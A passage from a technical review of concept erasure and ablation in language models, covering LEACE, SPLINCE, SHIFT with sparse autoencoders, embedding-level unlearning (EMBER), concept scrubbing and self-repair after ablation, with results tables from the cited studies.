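LEACE imposes only the first condition. In the nurse example, c points along (0.6, 1). The average nurse differs from the average surgeon by (1, 0.6), because more nurses are women, so t points along that vector. SPLINCE maps c to zero and leaves t unchanged.

SPLINCE cannot resolve the conflict between overall and conditional erasure. It leaves nurses and surgeons of the same gender 1.82 apart, compared with 0.86 after the ordinary projection, but it also leaves women and men in the same profession 1.09 apart instead of 0.51. The gender gap is 0.6 times the profession gap after either method, as the theorem requires.

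Holstege and colleagues proved that SPLINCE and LEACE give identical predictions if one refits a linear readout without regularisation. Both delete the same direction, and the refitted weights can compensate for any stretching of the remaining space. Accordingly, the two methods differed by at most 0.009 in AUC on the X-rays for refitted linear classifiers.

The choice matters when the readout is frozen, or when training penalises large weights. If an edit shrinks the task signal, a readout needs larger weights to use it, and the penalty discourages them. Holstege and colleagues tested this on *Bias in Bios* by predicting whether someone was a professor. Gender correlated with the answer to varying degrees in the training sets, but the two were uncorrelated in the test set. When they refitted the readout with a penalty, SPLINCE's advantage over LEACE grew with the correlation, both in overall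 accuracy and for the combination of gender and profession with the lowest accuracy. They found the same pattern when removing information about which language online comments were written in from a classifier of toxic text.

To test a frozen readout, they edited the last layer of three Llama models and had the models continue sentences such as "the plumber wanted that". Each occupation had a stereotype score, high for "plumber" and low for "nurse", and a factual score, high for "waiter" and low for "waitress". The table gives the factor by which a one-unit rise in each score multiplied the odds of "he" over "she". A factor of 1 means no effect.

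| Model | Score | No removal | LEACE | SPLINCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Stereotype | 3.59 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Llama 2 7B | Factual | 15.71 | 12.14 | 24.27 |
| Llama 3 8B | Stereotype | 3.98 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3 8B | Factual | 19.02 | 7.68 | 13.43 |

Both methods almost eliminated the effect of stereotypes, and SPLINCE kept more of the factual effect. In Llama 2, however, SPLINCE made the factual effect much stronger than it was originally, so it arguably did not preserve it. The stereotype figures also ended slightly below 1, which means that among occupations with the same factual score, a male stereotype now slightly favoured "she". This may be the same reversal as in the nurse example, because erasure removes the overall covariance with stereotypes while the factual signal remains. Holstege and colleagues did not test that explanation.

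They also report that SPLINCE sometimes fails in a model's middle layers, because keeping the task covariance can distort the representation badly. Pont and Garth instead transform the representation before erasure so that removing the feature harms task performance less. This raised accuracy on the worst-performing group by an average of 21.89 points at a similar level of leakage.

### When a proxy is good evidence

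A proxy is another feature that correlates with the removed one and can stand in for it. Some proxies are also legitimate evidence for the task. Suppose "paediatric ward" appears more often in women's biographies than in men's. A classifier that uses the phrase to recognise nurses will treat men and women differently, but the phrase also describes the person's work. The word "husband" also correlates with gender but is hardly evidence that someone is a nurse.

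One answer is that reliance on legitimate proxies should not count as a remainder. The goal was to stop the model from using gender, and the model is supposed to use descriptions of people's work. Kumar and colleagues take roughly this view: part of a representation belongs to a feature only if it would change when the feature changed, and removal should leave everything else alone. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* uses a similar idea, imputation, which permits whatever the task label already reveals.

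This answer is less precise than it looks. The definition gives a clear result for the length of a synthetic text, but for a biography someone has to decide how far the imagined change extends. If people's choice of specialty depends partly on their gender, a female nurse on a paediatric ward might have worked elsewhere had she been a man, so the phrase about her ward might change too.

The other answer is that every difference in treatment counts, whatever the classifier used to produce it. If a recruiter's software overlooks a qualified woman, she is no better off because it relied on her vocabulary instead of her pronouns. The TPR gap fits this view. It is closely related to equal opportunity, a fairness criterion that requires equal success rates for qualified people in each group. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that making a classifier oblivious to gender does not generally satisfy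 such criteria.

Predictive power alone doesn't show whether a proxy is legitimate. A chest tube strongly predicts pneumothorax, but it is usually there because doctors have already found the condition. A detector that relies on tubes will do worst on untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis.

The two answers differ on the smallest gap an edit should leave, so they give different fractions removed. If an edit reduces a gap from 0.20 to 0.10, and legitimate evidence alone would produce a gap of 0.08, the edit has removed 0.10 of a removable 0.12 (83 percent) under the first answer and 0.10 of 0.20 (50 percent) under the second.

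The clean classifiers of Kumar and colleagues suggest that one could estimate the 0.08 by training a classifier on women only and measuring its gap on everyone. When all the training biographies are women's, "husband" can't help by revealing gender, but "paediatric ward" still helps to tell nurses from surgeons. The estimate would be rough, since the classifier might recognise men less well merely because it had never seen their biographies.

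## Copies in other layers, tokens and learned features

In the biography experiments, INLP, RLACE and LEACE edited the last vector before the readout. The readout receives information only through that vector, so copies of gender elsewhere in the network cannot explain the remaining gaps. Copies matter when several layers follow the edit, or when the edit changes only some of the words in a text or some of the learned features at a layer.

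### How copies hide an effect

Suppose five copies of a feature influence an output. If the output adds them up with equal weights, ablating one removes 20 percent of the effect. If any one copy is enough to produce the full effect, you have to ablate all five to remove any of it. The copies can also form a chain, in which the network computes each copy from the one before and only the last affects the output directly. Ablating any copy then removes the whole effect.

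| Arrangement | One copy ablated | Four copies ablated | All five ablated | Sum of the five single ablations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The output adds the copies | 20% | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| Any one copy is enough | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| The copies form a chain | 100% | 100% | 100% | 500% |

A researcher who ablates components one at a time would therefore find nothing when any one copy is enough, and might wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use the feature. Comparing separate ablations with a joint one helps to avoid this mistake. If the separate effects add up to less than the joint effect, the copies can stand in for each other. If they add up to more, the copies probably lie along the same path. (Self-repair, in which other components change their output after an ablation, can also make the separate effects look too small.)

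Strengthening a feature is a weaker test than removing it. Karvonen and colleagues point out that strengthening a few features can change a model's behaviour even if the concept is spread over many. Setting features to zero removes the concept's influence completely only if the researcher has found every feature that carries it.

### How a transformer makes copies

Current language models are transformers, which keep a separate vector for each token (a word or a piece of a word). Each layer computes something from these vectors and adds the result:

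new vector = old vector + F(old vectors)

Each layer adds to this running sum instead of overwriting it, so a gender component that enters with the word "she" stays unless a later layer cancels it. Another layer may also copy that component into a different direction. LEACE uses a single projection to remove every copy within one vector.

Copies at different tokens are harder to remove. Attention, the part of a layer that moves information between tokens, can copy gender from "she" to "surgeon" in "She is a surgeon". Erasing gender at "she" after that layer leaves the copy at "surgeon" in place. Erasing it only at "surgeon" may not last, because the next layer can copy it from "she" again.

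*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) traced this kind of copying for grammatical number. It studied how Pythia-70M, a small open language model, predicts the verb after phrases such as "The athlete that the managers like". The model detects that "athlete" is singular and promotes singular verbs directly. It also moves this information to the end of the relative clause and promotes singular verbs from there. However, the two routes share their early steps, and ablating only a few features destroyed the model's performance.

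Karvonen and colleagues mention another case, in which a model has to give the first letter of a word. In later layers, ablating features at the word itself has no effect because the information has already moved to the last token.

Finally, a later layer can recompute a feature from traces the edit left. For example, LEACE leaves a number unchanged if its average is zero for both genders and only its spread differs. If the next layer computes the number's absolute value, the difference in spread becomes a difference in averages, and a linear classifier can predict gender again.

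### Erasing at every layer

Concept scrubbing, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in *LEACE*, removes the linear traces of a property at every layer. It works through the network from the bottom:

1. Compute the vectors that enter the first layer for a large sample of text.
2. Fit LEACE to these vectors and apply it to them immediately.
3. Run the layer on the edited vectors to get the input to the next layer.
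4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the last layer.

An edit at one layer changes the vectors at every later layer. So although it would be simpler to run the unedited model once and fit LEACE separately at each layer, the later edits would no longer fit once all the edits were switched on together.

For example, suppose that in the unedited model women and men differ by (1, 1) on average at the second layer. The difference in the first number and half of the difference in the second are copied from the first layer. The other half comes from recomputation, such as the absolute value above. Editing the first layer removes the copied parts and leaves a difference of (0, 0.5). If we ignore whitening, an eraser fitted to the unedited model still projects out (1, 1), which turns this difference into (−0.25, 0.25). Women and men still differ in the second number and now also differ in the first. An eraser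 fitted after the first edit would remove the direction (0, 1) and leave no difference.

INLP removes too many dimensions for this purpose. According to Belrose and colleagues, applying it at several layers turns a transformer's output into gibberish.

They tested scrubbing on seven models from Meta's LLaMA and EleutherAI's Pythia families by erasing part-of-speech information from the input to every layer. They fitted the erasers on about four million automatically labelled tokens and evaluated the models on about four million others. The table gives the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of text using the model's predictions, so lower is better. The random control removes the same number of dimensions at every layer, chosen at random. SAL is an older linear eraser that ignores correlations between the numbers in a representation.

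| Model | No edit | Random directions | LEACE at every layer | SAL at every layer | Word frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

Removing random directions made almost no difference in these models, so losing some dimensions does not by itself explain the damage from LEACE. Belrose and colleagues conclude that language models rely heavily on linearly encoded part-of-speech information. They also note that using SAL alone would have exaggerated this reliance, because SAL damages more of the other information than LEACE does.

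LEACE may exaggerate it too. After scrubbing, three of the four Pythia models, including Pythia 12B, did worse than a baseline that uses only word frequencies. Losing part-of-speech information alone should not make a model that bad. The edits probably also disrupted other computations that use the same directions, and erasing random directions cannot control for that.

These results concern a property that language models need, so they don't show that scrubbing can remove a spurious cue while preserving task performance. Belrose and colleagues call for tests on much narrower concepts. They also didn't compare scrubbing with a single-layer edit in the same model. In BERT, erasing part of speech at one layer had only a mild effect before layer 8. Later layers may have recovered part of speech from other tokens, or BERT may not have used it much at those early layers.

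### The embedding table

A language model's first vectors come from its embedding table, which stores one vector for each token in the vocabulary. Many methods for deleting knowledge edit only the feed-forward parts of later layers. Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, argue that such methods miss knowledge in the embedding table. They intend their method, EMBER, to be combined with these methods.

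To erase a concept such as Harry Potter, EMBER approximates the embeddings of the relevant tokens as sums of shared directions. Each direction may contribute to only 1 percent of these tokens, so that it captures something specific. EMBER then looks for directions that contribute much more to tokens found only in texts about the concept than to tokens found only in ordinary text, and a language model checks the candidates. Finally, it subtracts those directions from the affected embeddings:

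new embedding = old embedding − δ × (estimated contribution of the concept)

With δ = 1 this removes exactly the estimated contribution, but Suslik and colleagues found that a larger δ often works better.

The experiments covered 18 concepts on Llama-3.1-8B and the smaller Gemma-2-2B. Before any edit, Llama answered 84.4 percent of multiple-choice questions about the concepts correctly, where guessing would give 25 percent. EMBER alone lowered accuracy to 45.8 percent, or 65 percent of the way to guessing, while changing at most 0.14 percent of the vocabulary. CRISP, which edits later layers, lowered accuracy to 36.9 percent, and adding EMBER lowered it further to 26.9 percent.

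Adding EMBER to RMU, another method that edits later layers, made the concept harder to relearn. Llama's accuracy was at chance with RMU alone (22.8 percent) and barely changed with EMBER (22.2 percent), but after further training on a few paragraphs about the concept, it rose to 70 percent with RMU alone and only 47 percent with both. After RMU alone, the embeddings apparently still contained something that made the knowledge easier to recover, even though the edited model could not use it to answer questions.

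The evidence that the embeddings store the concept is less clear than it looks from these figures. Suslik and colleagues replaced the embeddings of the same tokens with the average embedding, which deletes everything specific to those tokens, including whatever they store about the concept. Llama still answered 69.6 percent of the questions correctly. EMBER may have a larger effect partly because it subtracts too much, which pushes the embeddings away from the concept instead of just deleting a copy.

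EMBER can also miss copies of a concept. It edits English tokens, so a question in another language may still activate the concept. Gemma normally uses the same table to read tokens and to predict them, but EMBER edits only the copy used for reading. Suslik and colleagues acknowledge that someone could restore the deleted information by copying the unedited table back.

All 18 concepts are topics or bodies of knowledge, such as World War II, and none is a spurious cue in a classifier. But gender in biographies is likely to depend on the embeddings at least as much as these concepts do, because words like "she" and "husband" indicate it directly.

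### One concept, many learned features

Sparse autoencoders offer a way to find copies without deciding in advance where to look. An autoencoder rewrites a representation x as

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε

where each v is a learned direction, each f says how active that feature is, b is a constant and ε is the error. Training makes most of the activities zero for any given token, which tends to produce features that a person can interpret. Ablating a feature sets its f to zero.

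Training an autoencoder does not ensure that gender becomes one feature. An autoencoder with more features often splits a broad concept into narrower ones. It might have separate features for "she", women's first names and words about motherhood, and ablating one would leave the others in place.

A feature can also unexpectedly fail to activate on some examples of its concept. If an autoencoder's feature for "actress" includes the female part of the meaning, its general feature for women can stay inactive on that word, which makes the representation sparser. Researchers call this absorption. Karvonen and colleagues give the example of a feature for words starting with S that might be active on 95 percent of such words and inexplicably miss the rest. Someone who ablated the general feature would not notice that other features had absorbed part of the concept.

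The error ε can also contain gender information, and ablating features does not change ε. In the autoencoders that Marks and colleagues used, the error accounted for 1 to 15 percent of the variance.

### Choosing features by hand

Marks and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to remove gender from a profession classifier, with a method they call SHIFT. The classifier was a linear readout on Pythia-70M, trained only on male professors and female nurses. Gender and profession each predicted every training label, so nothing in the training data indicated which one the classifier was supposed to use.

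SHIFT has four steps:

1. Estimate how much each learned feature contributes to the classifier's accuracy on the training data. The features come from autoencoders for every layer, including the outputs of attention and of the feed-forward parts.
2. Have a person inspect the important features and judge whether each is relevant to the task.
3. Set the irrelevant ones to zero.
4. Optionally, train the classifier further on the same biased data.

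The first step found 67 features, and Marks and colleagues judged 55 of them irrelevant. They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male professors, male nurses, female professors and female nurses:

| Classifier | Accuracy for profession | Agreement with gender | Accuracy in the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After ablation | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
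| After ablation and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Oracle, trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

"Agreement with gender" is how often the classifier predicts "nurse" for a woman or "professor" for a man. A classifier that ignores gender should score about 50 percent.

If the oracle represents complete removal, ablation removed 33.4 of 38.0 points of agreement with gender, or 88 percent. For accuracy in the worst group, the same calculation gives 76 percent. Retraining raised the two figures to 93 and 96 percent.

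After retraining, the classifier was more accurate and depended on gender slightly less, even though gender predicted every label in the biased data and retraining could easily have brought it back. Something other than surviving copies of gender therefore probably caused much of the shortfall after ablation. The ablated features may also have carried some profession information, or the old readout may no longer have suited the edited representation. With LEACE on the biographies, by contrast, refitting the readout made the gap larger.

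Ablating learned features worked much better than ablating neurons, the individual numbers in the network's vectors. Marks and colleagues used the balanced data to pick the 55 neurons that contributed most to predicting gender. Ablating these neurons raised profession accuracy to only 75.5 percent and left agreement with gender at 73.2 percent.

The general-purpose autoencoders may still have missed part of the concept. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) trained the autoencoders further on text resembling the biographies and then used them in SHIFT. Accuracy in the worst group rose by 12.5 percent. Either better gender features or a cleaner separation of gender from profession could explain this gain.

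### Which of the 55 features mattered

Ten of the 55 features come from the autoencoder just after the embedding table. The post *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* reports the results of ablating these ten and the remaining 45 separately. The last column below gives the gain in profession accuracy as a fraction of the oracle's gain.

| Features ablated | Accuracy for profession | Accuracy in the worst group | Share of the possible gain |
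|---|---|---|---|
| 10 after the embeddings | 85.6% | 72.3% | 76% |
| 45 elsewhere | 84% | 58.5% | 71% |
| All 55 | 88.5% | 76.0% | 86% |

The gains from the separate ablations add up to 147 percent, far more than the 86 percent from ablating everything. The copies therefore seem to form a chain more than a set of backups. The later features probably get much of their gender information from the embeddings, so ablating either one removes most of the effect. If any one copy had been enough to produce the effect, each separate ablation would have achieved little.

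Part of the overlap could instead arise because accuracy changes only when answers change. Once the gender signal is too weak to outweigh the profession signal in most biographies, weakening it further changes few answers. Two ablations could then each raise accuracy a lot even if they removed completely different copies.

Deleting words worked about as well as SHIFT. A classifier trained on layer 1 of the same model, after pronouns and gendered titles were removed from the text, reached 93.7 percent accuracy overall and 89.2 percent in the worst group. On layer 4, which SHIFT's classifier used, accuracy was only 86.5 percent, although the oracle reached 93 percent there. Perhaps the layers in between had computed gender from first names and other remaining clues, but the post includes no test of this.

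The post concludes that the task is too simple to validate SHIFT, because an autoencoder that detects only particular words would do well on it. Success on this task is weak evidence that SHIFT would work on cues that a model computes over many layers, such as whether the writer of a question wants to be flattered.

### A score for removal

SHIFT requires a person to inspect every feature. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024) automated this step, and *SAEBench* adopted the automated version as its test of spurious correlation removal. The score is the fraction of the spurious feature's effect that is removed, measured by profession accuracy, where the oracle's accuracy counts as complete removal. The last column of the table above uses the same calculation.

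To choose the features, the test trains a separate probe for gender and ranks each feature by

(v · p) × (average activity for one gender − average activity for the other)

where v is the feature's direction and p contains the probe's weights. A feature ranks high if it points along the probe's direction and is more active for one gender. The test then ablates the 5, 10, 20, 50, 100 or 500 highest-ranked features.

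The number of features ablated matters because a concept can be split across several features. Ablating five would be plenty if gender were a single feature, but if it were spread evenly over 40, ablating 20 would leave half of the signal. Ablating hundreds may not solve the problem, because they could include features the classifier needs to recognise professions. The 2024 paper found that more features had to be ablated in larger models before differences between autoencoders became clear, and it describes the best number as an open problem. In *SAEBench*, the ranking of autoencoder designs was stable from 5 to 50 features but not at 500.

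Karvonen and colleagues found that most autoencoder designs scored lower when the number of features increased from about 4,000 to 65,000. Some decline is expected if the number of ablated features stays fixed, because they make up a smaller share of a larger autoencoder. But the decline persisted for most designs across a range of ablation sizes, which suggests splitting or absorption. The main exception was the Matryoshka autoencoder, which learns broad and narrow features at the same time and generally scored higher as its size increased.

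The score provides little information about copies in other layers, because the classifier reads the autoencoder's output directly and no later layer can restore the gender information. This may also be why the 2024 paper got good results with a single autoencoder, whereas SHIFT used autoencoders throughout the network.

### Another seed, another set of features

A list of gender features also depends on which autoencoder is used. Two autoencoders trained on the same data but initialized with different random seeds learn partly different features. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested whether ablating a feature in one has the same effect as ablating its counterpart in the other.

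Li used two image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP, and paired the features so that their directions agreed as closely as possible overall. For each pair, Li ablated the two features separately and compared the resulting changes in the model's output, δ and δ′:

error = (sum of ‖δ′ − δ‖²) / (sum of ‖δ‖²)

An ablation counts as carrying over if the error is at most 0.25. A counterpart just meets this threshold if it changes the output in the same direction but half as much.

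Across three combinations of model, layer and autoencoder size, 12 to 70 percent of the pairs passed. None passed when Li shuffled the pairs or used an autoencoder whose directions stayed random, so the passes were not accidental. Even in the combination with the highest pass rate, almost a third of the ablations did not carry over.

Features can fail this test even if they point in exactly the same direction, because they may be active on different parts of an image. Applied to what the two features add at the edited layer, the error is

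1 + r² − 2rcρ

where r is the ratio of their overall activity, c the cosine between their directions, and ρ how closely their activities match across the image. With identical directions and equal overall activity (c = r = 1), a match of ρ = 0.8 gives an error of 0.4, well above the limit. Li found that this calculation predicted the result of the full test for all but 1.3 percent of the pairs or fewer, depending on the setting. Most failures were therefore already present at the edited layer and did not arise in the layers after it.

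The test compares single features, so it doesn't show that the effect of removing a whole concept would depend as strongly on the seed. If one autoencoder has a single feature for women and another splits it into three, the single feature might not pass the test when paired with any of the three, yet ablating all three could have the same effect as ablating the single feature.

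## How other components respond when one is ablated

Ablating a component changes the input of every component after it, so those components may change their output too. Researchers call these changes self-repair if they offset part of the lost effect. Self-repair happens within a single run of the model, without any change to the weights. A static copy of a feature, by contrast, contributes the same amount whether or not another copy is ablated.

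### Direct and total effect

A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, then turns the scores into probabilities. Each component adds a vector to a running sum, and the final sum determines the logits. One can therefore calculate a component's direct effect, which is how much its own vector adds to a particular logit. Its total effect is how much that logit changes when one ablates the component and lets everything after it run on the altered input.

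Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, give an example with an attention head, one of several units that work in parallel in an attention layer. The head adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct token, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2. Later changes made up the difference:

self-repair = change in logit − change in direct effect = −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3

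Self-repair after an ablation could happen because another component starts adding to the logit, or because one that had been subtracting from it stops. Rushing and Nanda call the second case anti-erasure. Suppose one component adds 1 to a logit and a later one reads this signal and subtracts 0.7. Ablating the first also stops the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3 instead of 1. That counts as 0.7 of self-repair, although no other component has taken over the first one's work.

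### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Researchers first noticed self-repair in GPT-2 Small, on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the model has to supply the indirect object, "Mary". Heads called name movers copy the name to the output. When the researchers ablated these heads, other heads in later layers, which became known as backup name movers, contributed more. One suspected cause was dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training.

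McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, also found that later layers can compensate when one is ablated, in DeepMind's 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, which was trained without dropout. They used 1,209 prompts that require a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they replaced one layer's output with its output on a different prompt and compared the later layers' direct effects before and after. In one example, ablating layer 18's attention made layer 20's attention contribute more. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads.

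Late feed-forward layers responded differently. They had been lowering the logit of the model's top answer, and after the ablation they lowered it less. At middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70 percent of the lost logit. Their relative importance varied with depth, and by layer 23 of 32 almost all of the response came from feed-forward layers lowering the logit less.

### Rescaling and noise

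Rushing and Nanda ablated single heads rather than whole layers, and used ordinary text rather than factual prompts. They found self-repair in several model families, but it was rarely complete and varied greatly from token to token. For the same head, changes later in the model might restore almost none of the lost effect on one token and more than all of it on another.

Some of the repair doesn't come from other heads or neurons at all. Before computing the logits, a transformer divides the final vector by a number S that is proportional to its length, a step called layer normalisation. Ablating a head usually shortens the vector, so S falls to a smaller value S′ and everything left in the vector counts for more:

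change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. A 2 percent change in the length offsets more than half of the loss.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling makes up for around 30 percent of a head's direct effect, averaged across many layers. They describe the number as a rough indication rather than a precise measurement, partly because they had to limit each token's percentage to between 0 and 100. Elsewhere they say that rescaling explains 30 percent of self-repair, which is a different quantity.

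A few neurons in the last feed-forward layer also did a lot of the repair. In Llama-7B, in over 40 percent of cases, a single neuron out of the layer's 11,008 compensated for at least 10 percent of one head's direct effect. But different neurons compensated on different text. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked among the top ten on more than 16 percent of the tokens tested. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single clear explanation.

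### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, propose a single explanation. They had four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judge whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false counterpart that differed only in the fact asserted. In each model, they identified a "core" of one or two neurons that account for much of the model's verdict.

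Instead of deleting the core's signal, they varied its strength. Suppose a core neuron has an activity of 3 for a true statement and 1 for its false partner. The midpoint, 2, favours neither verdict. For the true statement, one can set the activity to

2 + λ

where λ is the dose. The neuron behaves normally at λ = 1, carries no signal at λ = 0, and carries the false statement's signal at λ = −1. Every ablation corresponds to some dose. Setting this neuron to zero, for instance, is a dose of −2, which is twice the strength of the opposite signal.

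At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured how much every later unit contributed to the correct verdict. They replaced the unit's activity with its value for the partner statement and recorded how far the correct answer's lead in logits fell. Between λ = −1 and λ = 1, they argue, the contribution follows a straight line:

contribution = own + γλ

Here "own" is what the unit contributes regardless of the core's signal, and γ is its response to that signal. For one Mistral neuron that promotes the word "false", the line is about −0.39 − 0.40λ. This neuron contributes −0.79 in the normal model (λ = 1) and −0.39 when the core's signal is removed (λ = 0). A deletion experiment would record the rise of 0.40 as repair, but the neuron still works against the correct verdict, only less strongly. Ahmad and colleagues call units with a negative γ counterweights and units with a positive γ relays.

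Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 units, chosen because their output weights promote or suppress words about truth or falsity. The slope γ was reliably different from zero for 68 of them, 52 counterweights and 16 relays. A nonzero slope doesn't show that a unit's response is linear. When they fitted lines at three doses and predicted the contributions at two doses in between, the lines explained 65 to 91 percent of the variance, depending on the model. A curve through the same three points predicted the contributions better, although the curvature was slight. The responses level off beyond λ = −1.

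Not all 52 counterweights oppose the correct verdict in the normal model. One in Mistral has the line 0.30 − 0.08λ, so it contributes +0.22 before any ablation (λ = 1), even though its response to the core is negative (−0.08).

The core's importance is also easy to overstate. Ahmad and colleagues report that it carries 53 to 57 percent of the total effect, depending on the model, but they measured this by giving the core the opposite signal, which reverses the original signal as well as removing it. In Llama, this swap reduced the combined lead of the correct answers from 7.78 to 3.67. If the core carried the whole verdict, the swap would take the lead to −7.78, a fall of 200 percent. If the effect is linear, removing the signal without reversing it would reduce the lead by about 26 to 28 percent.

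Ahmad and colleagues found that rescaling explains at most 4.5 percent of the response, while Rushing and Nanda's figure is 30 percent. These results may not conflict, because the lower figure covers three example neurons and comes from swaps rather than deletions. A swap replaces one large output with another, so it does not necessarily shorten the final vector. Ahmad and colleagues accept that rescaling matters more for deletions.

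### Recruitment or release

On this account, ablation releases opposition that was already present in the normal model. The rival view is that ablation activates backups that had been dormant. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to find such backups. It removes the main components, then measures how much the effect of ablating each remaining component increases. If ablating a head lowers the output by 0.1 logits in the normal model but by 0.6 once the name movers are gone, the head scores 0.5. The method recovered the known backup heads in GPT-2, and Gong and colleagues also applied it to eight other models. They show that measuring components one at a time in the normal model can fail to distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant component.

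A rising contribution is compatible with both views, though. Suppose a component adds 1 to a logit, and consider three ways in which a later component might respond as the first one's signal is reduced:

| Signal remaining | Counterweight adds | Gradual backup adds | Switch adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0% | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Comparing the normal model with a full deletion can't distinguish the three cases, because each contribution rises by 1 when the signal disappears. The counterweight differs from the other two in its contribution in the normal model, and the gradual backup differs from the switch when only part of the signal is removed.

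The dose experiments are good evidence that the units with clear slopes are not switches. They are weaker evidence against backups, because a gradual backup has the same slope as a counterweight and differs only in the constant. One Mistral neuron's contribution follows the line 0.095 − 0.093λ, so it is almost zero in the normal model (λ = 1) and 0.095 once the core's signal is gone (λ = 0). Ahmad and colleagues would call this neuron a counterweight, but "dormant backup" describes it just as well, so the dispute is partly about terminology.

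Ahmad and colleagues also tested the GPT-2 circuit in which the backup heads were discovered. They varied the signal of two name movers and measured ten heads in later layers. Seven responded linearly, all with negative slopes, and five of these were backup name movers. Two other backup name movers did not respond measurably. The head with the steepest slope, seven times as steep as the next, suppresses whichever name the model is about to predict.

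Rushing and Nanda suggest why backup heads might respond gradually. When the researchers gave these heads the input that the name movers normally receive, the heads started moving names too. Backup heads also move names in some ordinary text. They may therefore be ordinary name movers that do little when an earlier head has already moved the name.

In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) ablated ten name-retrieving heads in GPT-2 XL and measured how much each kind of response contributed. Changes later in the model restored 0.97 logits. Heads that suppress the predicted name contributed 0.32 of this by subtracting less, all other heads and feed-forward layers contributed 0.51, and rescaling contributed the remaining 0.14. The 0.51 isn't all recruitment, because it includes the effect of any other component that subtracted less.

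In another experiment, Gupta and colleagues removed the retrieval heads' output from the input to selected backup heads but left it in place for the rest of the network. The backup heads barely responded, although they had responded to a full ablation. They must therefore react mainly to changes in other components rather than to the missing output itself.

Neither account has broad support yet. Ahmad and colleagues studied one true-or-false task and one small circuit, and they say that components might genuinely switch on elsewhere. The amount of repair also varies a lot between models. Gupta and colleagues compared six sizes of Pythia on the name task, removing a direct effect of roughly 0.8 logits from each:

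| Model size | Direct effect removed | Actual loss | Share repaired | Loss with responding heads held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 108% | 0.73 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | 128% | 0.82 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 104% | 0.46 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 46% | 1.77 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 32% | 0.91 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 32% | 1.02 |

The three smallest models more than made up for the loss, while the two largest restored about a third of it. In the last column, Gupta and colleagues held the backup and suppression heads at their normal output. The loss grew in every model, so these heads' responses matter. But in the 2.8B model the loss grew to twice the direct effect, so holding the heads fixed evidently does more than cancel the repair.

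### Consequences for a spurious feature

All these studies ablate components that do useful work, such as recalling facts, retrieving names or predicting ordinary text. None of them measures self-repair after a spurious feature is ablated, such as gender in a profession classifier.

For a spurious feature, it matters a great deal whether ablation stops a counterweight or activates a backup. Suppose a component raises the score for "nurse" by 1 for women but not for men. In one model, a later counterweight responds to this signal by subtracting 0.4. In another, a later backup adds 0.6 for women, but only after the component is ablated.

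| Later component | Gender effect before ablation | After ablation | After ablation, later component held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterweight | 0.6 | 0 | −0.4 |
| Backup | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |

With the counterweight, ablating the component leaves no difference between men and women, even though the ablation's total effect is smaller than the component's direct effect. Ahmad and colleagues' linear model has the same consequence in general. If the core is set to a constant, any information about the class that remains in a later unit must have reached it by another route.

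With the backup active, the ablation removes only 40 percent of the effect. But the backup can treat women differently only if information about their gender still reaches it, perhaps from a copy at another token. Recruitment of a backup can therefore explain the remaining effect only if some source of the feature survives the ablation.

This also complicates the test of holding other components at their pre-ablation values. A backup held fixed stays inactive, so the remainder disappears. But a counterweight held fixed keeps subtracting 0.4 for women, which creates a gender effect in the opposite direction. That opposite effect could cancel a gender effect that survived by another route, making it look as though a backup had caused the remainder. The test therefore also requires measuring what the later component contributes before the ablation.

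Some of the biography experiments edited the last vector before a linear readout, so no later component could respond. SHIFT also edited earlier layers of Pythia-70M, where later components could have acted as backups. But the gains from ablating its gender features separately added up to more than the gain from ablating them together, which is weak evidence that backups for gender had little effect in that model.

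## What returns when the model is trained again

Self-repair offsets part of an ablation without any change to the weights. Further training can bring back much more of a removed feature, even if it changes only the last layer. The clearest measurement is in *LEACE*. Belrose and colleagues erased gender from BERT's representations of the biographies, then measured the TPR gap with both an old readout and a new one.

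### Two readouts for the same vectors

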